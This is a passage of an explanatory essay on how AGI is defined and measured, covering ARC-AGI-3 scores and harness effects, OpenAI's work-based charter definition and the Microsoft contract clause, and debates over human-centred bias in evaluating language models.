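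A system's score can therefore differ from the percentage of games it solves. A system that finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score about 63 per cent. A system that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game but always failed the fifth would score 67 per cent.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it excludes people who failed. The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

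ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's formula than the puzzles are, because it counts experience within each game. The foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. The two kinds of efficiency differ somewhat, since a player who already understands a game still needs actions to win it and could lose marks through poor planning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a system that plays like a person may not have formed the same ideas about the game. The count begins with the first move, so it leaves out everything the system learned before the test.

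### From 0.50 per cent to 99.9 per cent

At the March launch, the best of the leading models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 per cent in the foundation's revised figures. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, with results that depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games at six settings for how much the model reasons:

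| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. A model plays by answering a long series of requests, and it can reason in private before each answer. With the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, a step called "compaction", so that the model can still use its earlier work.

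OpenAI had argued for this arrangement in July, after studying Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI measured this itself, and the public games are easier than the others.

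### Which figure measures the system

ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness because this harness puts every developer's model under the same conditions and leaves the model to decide what to remember, which the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to do. Outsiders can also read the notes, but not the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

Results with other harnesses give another reason for caution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one version of a game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores achieved with such a harness partly reflect its designers' ingenuity. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official 30.16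 per cent. Such a score is weak evidence of the model's ability until someone else has checked which games it covers and what the harness contributes.

The Duke objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's own work and does not supply strategies for these games. OpenAI says it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Probably few of them would have reached the baseline if they had had to reconstruct the game from a few notes after every move.

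TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores higher with no reasoning in the adapter (96.7 per cent) than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness (62.7 per cent). The harness therefore matters a great deal, but the headline overstates its role, because the adapter could not have produced Astra's score without a much better model than GPT-5.6 Sol. That model reached only 38.3 per cent, even though OpenAI gave it similar help and the games were easier.

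The higher figure is the better estimate of how well Astra, as OpenAI sells it, plays these games. The lower one is better for comparison with other models' Standard scores, though even that comparison is not perfectly neutral, because the same interface can suit one model's training better than another's. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8 per cent, scores obtained with different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large for models tested within a few months of each other.

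### What a saturated score shows

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says Astra has surpassed human parity by this measure. Astra appears to have done so by understanding the games, since in its notes it invented a shorthand for their objects, rules and planned moves.

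ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and stops short of Greg Brockman's personal verdict on the model. When it launched the test, it said that a saturated score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, all of which much of life lacks. Astra was also not efficient in every respect. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include.

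The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because this covers every skill humans can learn, a clear failure on one ARC test counts strongly against a claim of AGI, while a pass covers only a small sample of those skills. It is therefore reasonable to replace a saturated test with a new one. But the foundation has not specified what results would be enough to establish that a system is AGI, so its definition can't yet be used to confirm such a claim, only to reject it.

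ARC Prize has not announced a successor, though it says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Testing those abilities might mean abandoning the principle that every ARC test should be easy for humans. Newer models have also appeared, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from November 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 above Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index and gives no ARC-AGI-3 scores. Astra already scores 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter results, which leaves almost no room for a later model to show improvement there, though there is still room in the Standard results.

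### Whether slow learning makes a system less intelligent

A critic of Chollet can argue that intelligence is what a system can do, however long it took to become able to do it. Similarly, patients have no reason to care whether an equally good surgeon trained for six years or twelve. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is partly in dialogue form, one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity and not a process. The other doubts that the everyday notion reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

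The critic is right about operations that both surgeons have mastered, and Chollet agrees that skill is the proper measure when only a known task matters. It is harder to choose between the surgeons when a patient has a condition that neither has seen. The one who trained quickly may adapt better, but the slower one may have spent the extra years on unusual cases. We would learn more by testing both on unfamiliar cases than by comparing their years of training. A system's slow learning in the past is therefore not a defect in itself, but a system that can't learn quickly now will have trouble with anything new.

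Language models need far more text than a child hears, yet Astra mastered unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Its efficiency under Chollet's formula depends on when you start counting its experience. If you start with the untrained network, all the training text counts as experience, and the efficiency is very low. If you start with the first move of a game, what the model learned from that text is part of its priors, and the formula includes only the part relevant to the game.

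Defenders of language models can argue that people also benefit from preparation that isn't counted, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce core knowledge and Chollet counts only the knowledge, not the time. His partial answer is that evolution can pass on only a little information through the genes, and only about stable features of the world. Nobody is born with practice at a particular kind of video game, but a model can get a great deal of it in training. Astra's efficiency is therefore less impressive the more closely its training material resembled the games. ARC Prize reduces the risk of such a resemblance by testing on private games designed to be unlike the public ones, but we can't tell from a count of actions how much relevant practice a model had before its first move.

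## Definitions based on economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". Unlike Chollet's formula, which gives a system less credit the more relevant practice it has had, this definition depends only on whether the system can do the work. OpenAI first published the charter in April 2018, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in a copy from March 2019. Anyone applying the definition would have to decide how to interpret nearly every word, even though it sounds concrete.

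### The charter's wording

Business Standard takes "highly autonomous" to mean that the system works without a human directing every action. In their 2019 blog post *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead and imagined a computer that needs "minimal human input". Neither phrase sets a limit on human involvement. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Astra is less autonomous if autonomy is measured by interruptions, although a good employee would have asked the same question.

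The plural "systems" might allow a collection of programs that each do one job. Microsoft and OpenAI used the singular, "a highly autonomous system", in their 2019 contract, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The singular requires one system to do all the jobs.

The charter's term "outperform" is stricter than "match". A system that did every job exactly as well as people, at a hundredth of the cost, would meet the definition only if cost counts as part of performance. The charter also doesn't specify whether the system has to beat the average person in an occupation or the best one.

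The phrase "economically valuable work" could cover unpaid work, such as parents looking after their own children, since a nursery would charge for it. The phrase could also cover physical jobs such as roofing, since it doesn't exclude them. METR's stipulation is limited to non-physical work.

OpenAI has also defined AGI without mentioning work, describing it in *Our vision for the future of AGI* as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A program that gave better advice than any person, but did nothing unless asked, might meet this definition but not the charter's.

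### One system, several verdicts

"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be measured in tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations. They all work the same hours, and each occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks at which the system outperforms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | $80 | 9 of 10 |
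| Accountant | 10 | $60 | 9 of 10 |
| Office manager | 10 | $50 | 8 of 10 |
| Nurse | 30 | $40 | 3 of 10 |
| Cleaner | 40 | $20 | 0 of 10 |

The nurses' other seven tasks and all of the cleaners' tasks are physical. Whether this system is AGI depends on the reading:

| Reading of "most" | System's share | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 58% | Yes |
| Whole occupations | 0% | No |
| Working hours | 35% | No |
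| Wages | 52% | Yes |
| Hours of non-physical work | 90% | Yes |

The date of the list of work also matters. If the 30 office workers lose their jobs and retrain as nurses, the system's share of working hours falls from 35 to 18 per cent, although the system is no worse than before. Fixing the list at a particular year prevents this, but an old list can become too easy. A list from 1800 would be mostly farm work, much of which modern machinery can do better than people.

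### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a similar standard in 2005. His "employment test" requires machines to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers this even more demanding than Goertzel's test, in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

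Nilsson clearly meant to include physical work, since the occupations in his lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. His standard is lower than the charter's, though, because machines only have to do a job acceptably, not better than people. His test also counts only whole jobs, so the system in the example would score zero even though it does nine-tenths of what accountants do.

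Nilsson argued that engineers should pass the test with general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, not by building a separate program for each occupation. The charter does not require the ability to learn new jobs, so a system without it could still qualify.

### Testing AI on samples of work

Nobody can test a system on all the work in an economy, so researchers test it on samples. One such test, GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compare a model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which.

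When OpenAI launched GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, which it has since replaced. Both figures include ties, which would not count as outperforming. The test also leaves out physical work and much of the office work that surrounds a task. The model gets complete instructions, the necessary files and one attempt, so it doesn't have to find out what a vague client wants or revise a draft after a colleague objects.

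The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system in October 2025 met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. That figure is a year old, so it is not a reliable estimate of what current systems can do.

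The first results of the two tests differ nearly 20-fold, though both describe AI in the autumn of 2025. Some of the gap comes from the kind of work, since many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, while many GDPval tasks require documents. The freelance projects are also larger, so a system has more chances to spoil the result. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, and freelance design work is not typical of the economy. Someone who quoted only one of these tests in 2025 could have made AI look either nearly equal to professionals or almost useless.

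The results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 come from other tests, which Business Standard describes:

- OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.
- Agents' Last Exam consists of realistic office tasks. Astra scored 59.3 per cent.
- AutomationBench tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Astra scored 41.4 per cent.

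Without a human baseline, the score of 59.3 per cent can't show that a model outperforms humans at most office work, since office workers might score 40 per cent or 95 per cent on the same tasks. The scores also weight every task equally, regardless of its share of working hours or wages. Operating a computer is a way of doing many jobs, not a job in itself. The results are good evidence that Astra needs less supervision than Sol did, which is relevant to "highly autonomous", but they can't establish that it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

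### From doing tasks to replacing workers

Even a perfect score on sampled tasks would not show that a system could replace the people who do them. Workers also have to notice which tasks need doing, fit them in with other people's work and fix problems. Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and cannot catch its own errors, it will complete 20 consecutive steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time.

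Huxiu reports that an AI system running a San Francisco shop by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. New shops with human managers often lose money too, so this one case is weak evidence of how AI managers compare with people. But a test of separate tasks could easily miss a failure like late rent, because a system that can pay a bill may still not pay it on time.

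A technology can also replace workers without having their abilities. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so he thinks measuring AI against human abilities may be irrelevant to predicting how useful it will be. Supermarket self-checkouts, for example, would fail a test of a cashier's skills because they can't pick up a tin of soup, but they let shops employ fewer cashiers by having customers do the scanning.

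Employment figures are a poor substitute for a test of ability because they don't show whether AI outperforms the workers concerned. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. It also cites a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than expected. Both could be true, since a firm that AI has made more productive might hire more people overall but fewer beginners.

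### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that OpenAI insisted on limiting the partnership to these technologies. The company had started as a non-profit with a mission to make AGI benefit everyone, and the limit kept one investor from controlling the most powerful technology.

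The contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, used almost exactly the charter's definition. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’* describes how OpenAI gave its own board the power to decide when it had reached AGI. Any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licences, so OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by deciding that a vague phrase applied.

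Microsoft and OpenAI added a profit threshold for AGI in 2023. According to documents that The Information obtained and that Willison quotes from a summary, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this threshold did not replace the definition based on work. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* treats the figure as annual profits, but the wording that Willison quotes refers to total profits.

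The sum makes some sense as a contract term, because it marks the point at which the investors could receive everything OpenAI had promised them. But it was less exact than it looks, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits, and someone would have had to judge a forecast. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Several rights depended on the outcome:

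- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.
- The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so bringing in a third party was reasonable. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Two months earlier, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

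On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. On 27 April they changed the deal. According to Microsoft's announcement, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and these payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.

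Willison read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and so did The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies' terms support this reading for the licence and the payments, which now end on fixed dates. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel is gone. Microsoft's announcement mentions neither the panel nor AGI, so it doesn't directly confirm this. According to Huxiu, however, Greg Brockman told reporters in September that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft.

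The companies could make this change without deciding whether OpenAI was close to AGI. The Decoder cites The Information's report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon Web Services, which Microsoft feared would breach the contract. The companies had previously tried a phrase, a sum of money and a panel, and the two dates they settled on leave much less room for dispute. Fletcher and Khan's concern that the threshold rewards delay and vagueness therefore applies to the earlier versions.

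### Whether market value can stand in for intelligence

Thurrott objects that AGI is a technical term and calls defining it by profits "patently ludicrous". This objection to the $100 billion threshold is hard to answer, because profits depend on chip prices, the number of competitors and the terms of OpenAI's contracts. Under this definition, a price war could delay AGI by years without making any model less capable.

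This objection applies less to the charter's definition, which requires a system to do the work well and uses the market only to choose which work counts. But market prices can still change whether a system counts as AGI. In the example above, the system passes on the wage reading with 52 per cent. If a new minimum wage doubled the cleaners' pay to $40, its share would fall to 43 per cent and it would no longer be AGI, even though the law had not made it less intelligent. An explanation of intelligence should also help to predict how a system will do on something new, which a list of occupations and their wages doesn't do.

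Defenders of the definition can reply that they aren't trying to explain intelligence. amistrongeryet's *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think. People choosing a career and governments that rely on income tax have good reason to ask that question, and they don't need to settle what intelligence is. Another advantage of the definition is that people already know how to judge much of the work, because they buy it every day.

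The reply works for jobs, but people also care about consequences that have little to do with employment. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says Astra can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended computer systems and exploit them largely by itself. Few people earn a living that way, so this ability would add almost nothing to a score weighted by hours or wages, however much damage it could do.

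## Whether human-centred definitions are biased

A definition that overlooks hacking because few people are paid for it is open to the charge of being anthropocentric, meaning centred on humans. Critics also say this of definitions that have much less to do with people, and the charge can mean any of four things:

- People formed the concept of intelligence by studying humans.
- The test consists of tasks that humans do.
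- The pass mark is a human level of performance.
- The system has to work the way a human mind or brain does.

Most definitions are human-centred in some of these ways but not in others.

| Definition | Concept from humans | Human tasks | Human pass mark | Human-like mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes | No | No | No |
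| Turing's imitation game | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profiles of mental abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Yes | Yes | Only in the ARC tests | No |
| Economically valuable work | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulating the brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The work-based definition gets a "no" for its concept because it never mentions intelligence. Skill-acquisition efficiency gets a "yes" for its tasks only because Chollet restricts them to human tasks, and his formula would work with any range of tasks. Ability profiles get a "mostly no" for mechanism because Hendrycks and colleagues judge a system by its results but are reluctant to credit workarounds, such as searching the internet instead of recalling a fact.

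### When a human standard is a fault

Basing the concept of general intelligence on humans does little harm as long as people are willing to revise it. People first learned about heat from what felt hot, but they now use thermometers to measure temperatures no one could survive.

Whether human tasks are a good choice depends on the purpose of the test. A government that wants to know whether AI could replace tax clerks has to test it on the tasks that tax clerks do. A regulator looking for dangerous abilities such as hacking needs a wider range of tasks.

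Using human performance as the pass mark makes sense when a machine might replace a person. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program needs to know which misses fewer tumours. The same pass mark can be a poor way to decide when a system becomes dangerous. A program that writes scam messages less well than a skilled fraudster could still do more harm, because it can send a million of them.

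Requiring a human-like mechanism is reasonable for psychologists who want a working model of the mind. Ying and colleagues also see practical uses for machines that at least behave like people, including in their mistakes and doubts. People can more easily predict what such a machine will do next, and researchers could try out a study on simulated participants before recruiting real ones. They argue that likeness matters most for questions with no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny. Human patterns of error might only hinder a machine that proves theorems.

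### Hidden ability

Even with a suitable definition, an examiner can reach a biased verdict by testing a machine as if it were a person. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024; final version in *Computational Linguistics*, March 2026) describe two such biases, both of which lead people to underestimate language models.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a bias they call "auxiliary oversight", which is the assumption that a system that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists know that a student can fail an exam in a subject she understands because she is nervous, or pass one in a subject she doesn't understand by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models worry a great deal about models passing tests without the ability being measured, and very little about models failing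 tests despite having it.

A model can fail a test because of how the question is asked. To find out whether a model has learned English grammar, an examiner can ask it which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results, presumably because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgments about grammar, which many fluent speakers would struggle to make.

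Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

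A model may also need to write out its working to solve a problem. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an OpenAI model arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. It got 17.7 per cent right when it had to answer at once, and 78.7 per cent when they added the words "Let's think step by step". Those words contain no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do most of the sums. The lower score was a fair measure of its mental arithmetic but a bad measure of whether it could solve the problems at all, as it would be for a student denied pen and paper for a long calculation.

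Some models can use extra computation without writing anything down. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars". After more rounds it switched to "glow sticks", the correct answer.

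### Deciding what counts as an excuse

Someone determined to defend a model could blame every failure on some auxiliary factor, and then no test result would count against the model. The dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell such factors from a lack of ability. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models solve them as well as the average person or better. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models were bad at without a tool for running code.

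The reply is reasonable, because counting is different from seeing an analogy. But people also have to keep track of positions in a shuffled alphabet, and they manage it. Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. They recommend looking inside the model to find out. This is good advice, but outsiders often can't follow it because developers don't release many of the leading models.

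A simpler check is to remove the suspected obstacle without helping with the ability being tested. For example, the examiner could add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, but not an explanation of how to solve the problems. If the examiner is comparing the model with people, the people should get the same change.

How much a hidden ability matters depends on who is asking. A customer who will only use a product in its standard form has little reason to care what it could do under ideal conditions, but a safety tester needs to know, because someone else may find the prompt that brings the ability out.

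### Different methods for the same task

Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias "mechanistic chauvinism". It leads people to conclude that a machine doesn't really have an ability solely because its method differs from the human one, even when it performs as well as people or better.

They use addition as an example. A program that stores a huge table of sums and their answers can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. But a network that has learned a general method can add, even if no human would use that method.

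Neel Nanda and colleagues found a real case of this in a small network they trained to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead learned to treat each number as an angle and combine the angles with trigonometry. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and by the end it also got nearly all of the others right, which a lookup table of the training pairs could not have done.

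The same experiment also shows that a network can have an ability its test results do not reveal. Early in training, the network memorised the training answers. It then developed the trigonometric method between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, but still did badly on new pairs because the memorised answers interfered. Its results improved only as these faded. To an examiner who tested it at the 9,000th pass, it would have seemed only to have memorised answers.

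Knowing a system's method still helps to predict its failures. The trigonometric network can't add 200 and 5, because its clock has no position for 200. An examiner who says that a system "can add" should therefore say over what range. But it is a mistake to mark the network down simply because people add differently.

A definition can also be biased. If the definition of memory includes facts about living brain cells, no silicon computer can have a memory, whatever tests show. Millière and Rathkopf want questions about a machine's abilities to stay open to evidence, so they compare how systems process information, regardless of what the systems are made of. They think human abilities are a good starting point, but that researchers may eventually find machine abilities that psychology has no names for. Chen, Belkin and their co-authors also accuse some AGI sceptics of human-centred bias.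 That accusation is easier to assess once we know which of the four senses they mean.

### Reading human abilities into matching output

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a system that answers like a human must think like one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this the "ascription fallacy" and takes a model called Centaur as its main case. Centaur's developers further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and it became good at predicting what people would choose. They presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition and reported that its internal activity had come to resemble human brain activity more closely.

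Centaur's developers trained it to match human choices, so it is no surprise that it does. Many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, just as a quartz watch and a pendulum clock can show the same time. To test this, the critics gave other leading language models information about a well-known decision task without training them on it. These models predicted people's behavior about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Models without Centaur's special training could also match human brain scans closely.

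Models that nobody had designed to resemble a mind matched people about as well as Centaur did. This removes most of the reason for thinking that Centaur works like a human mind, though it doesn't prove that Centaur works differently.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* goes further and withholds the word "cognitive" from nearly all current AI, including AlphaGo and GPT-5, because these systems don't explain how people plan or remember. That rule is sensible for psychology, but it would be mechanistic chauvinism to use it as a reason to doubt that AlphaGo can plan a game of Go.

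Anyone who requires a human-like mechanism has to say how closely it must match a person's. The paper quotes Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. The requirements could range from none, in which case any computer that gives the right output would qualify, to every possible one, in which case only a person would.

### Whether humans are general

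Using people as the standard for general intelligence assumes that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, denied this on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that we think of ourselves as general "but it's simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

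LeCun's main example was chess. Playing it well requires exploring a huge number of possible continuations, and people have too little memory to do this. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, apply the point to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time. Modern computers play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him isn't especially hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, not objectively, and that we overlook this because most of us are so bad at it.

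The example shows that the best human is far below the best possible player. The human level is therefore an arbitrary place for a definition of AGI to stop, at least for chess. But Goldfeder and colleagues replace one comparison with another when they call Carlsen bad at chess because computers are better. By the same reasoning, a much stronger program would make today's best programs bad at chess too.

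Chess is also an odd example of narrowness. How general an ability is depends on how many different things it covers, and a player can be weak at a game and still have learned it. People did not evolve to play chess, yet a child can learn it in an afternoon. Hassabis made a similar point when he said it was amazing that people could have invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

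However, his examples show the range of a civilisation more than of a single brain. No one person could design and build a 747 without colleagues, books and machines. If what people can do with this support counts as human generality, an AI system should also get credit for what it does with its tools.

### Different senses of "general"

Hassabis argues that a brain could in principle learn anything computable because brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines (general-purpose computers). He accepts that any real, finite system has to specialise to some extent. Goldfeder and colleagues argue from those finite limits that people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

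A toy problem shows how both claims can be true. A grid of 3 by 3 dots, each black or white, can form 512 different pictures. Suppose somebody has labelled each picture "yes" or "no", perhaps with no pattern at all. The number of possible labellings has 155 digits, but a person with a notebook could master any one of them by writing down 512 answers. A grid of 20 by 20 dots can form far more pictures than there are atoms in the observable universe (the number of pictures has 121 digits). No notebook could hold all the answers, and most of the labellings have no pattern that would make a shorter note possible.

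Hassabis's phrase "enough time and memory" in effect allows people external memory, such as a notebook, of any size. Goldfeder and colleagues insist on counting only the external memory that actually exists. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, but say their argument would hold even if it were.

Neither sense is much use for deciding whether an AI system is generally intelligent. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, so this kind of generality doesn't set people apart from very unintelligent machines. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to learn any task, since somebody has to write the program first. The sense that Goldfeder and colleagues use excludes every finite system, not just humans, because none could handle more than a tiny share of all possible problems.

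People usually mean something more modest. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many of LeCun's critics consider people generalists compared with calculators, even if people aren't the best at every task. By that standard, a person is more general than Deep Blue, and it makes sense to ask whether a language model is more general than a person. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is nearly all that the modest sense requires.

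The two sides agree about much of what people can and can't do. LeCun's side is right that human abilities are a small and peculiar selection from what is possible, which is a good reason not to treat them as the upper limit for AI. But we can still call people general, since the word doesn't have to mean unlimited.

### Three defences of the human yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their human standard by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. LeCun's side denies that people are an example, though anyone who uses "general" in the modest sense can accept that they are. But we can't learn from one example which of its features matter. Someone who had only seen wooden rowing boats might think that boats have to be wooden. The defence justifies starting with human abilities, as Millière and Rathkopf do, but not requiring every ability on the list.

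Examiners can also measure human performance, and nobody has a comparable measurement for an ideal agent. This is an advantage, although developers don't always use it. Ying and colleagues point out that surprisingly many tests of "human-like" performance include no human data. When they collected some, people agreed with the official answers to simple ethical questions 88 per cent of the time, but only 72 per cent of the time on whether an action was morally permissible. People can even disagree confidently about what they see, as millions did in 2015 over the colours of a dress in a photograph. So there is often no single human answer to compare a machine with. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the machine's answers with the whole spread of people's answers, which suits moral questions but not arithmetic.

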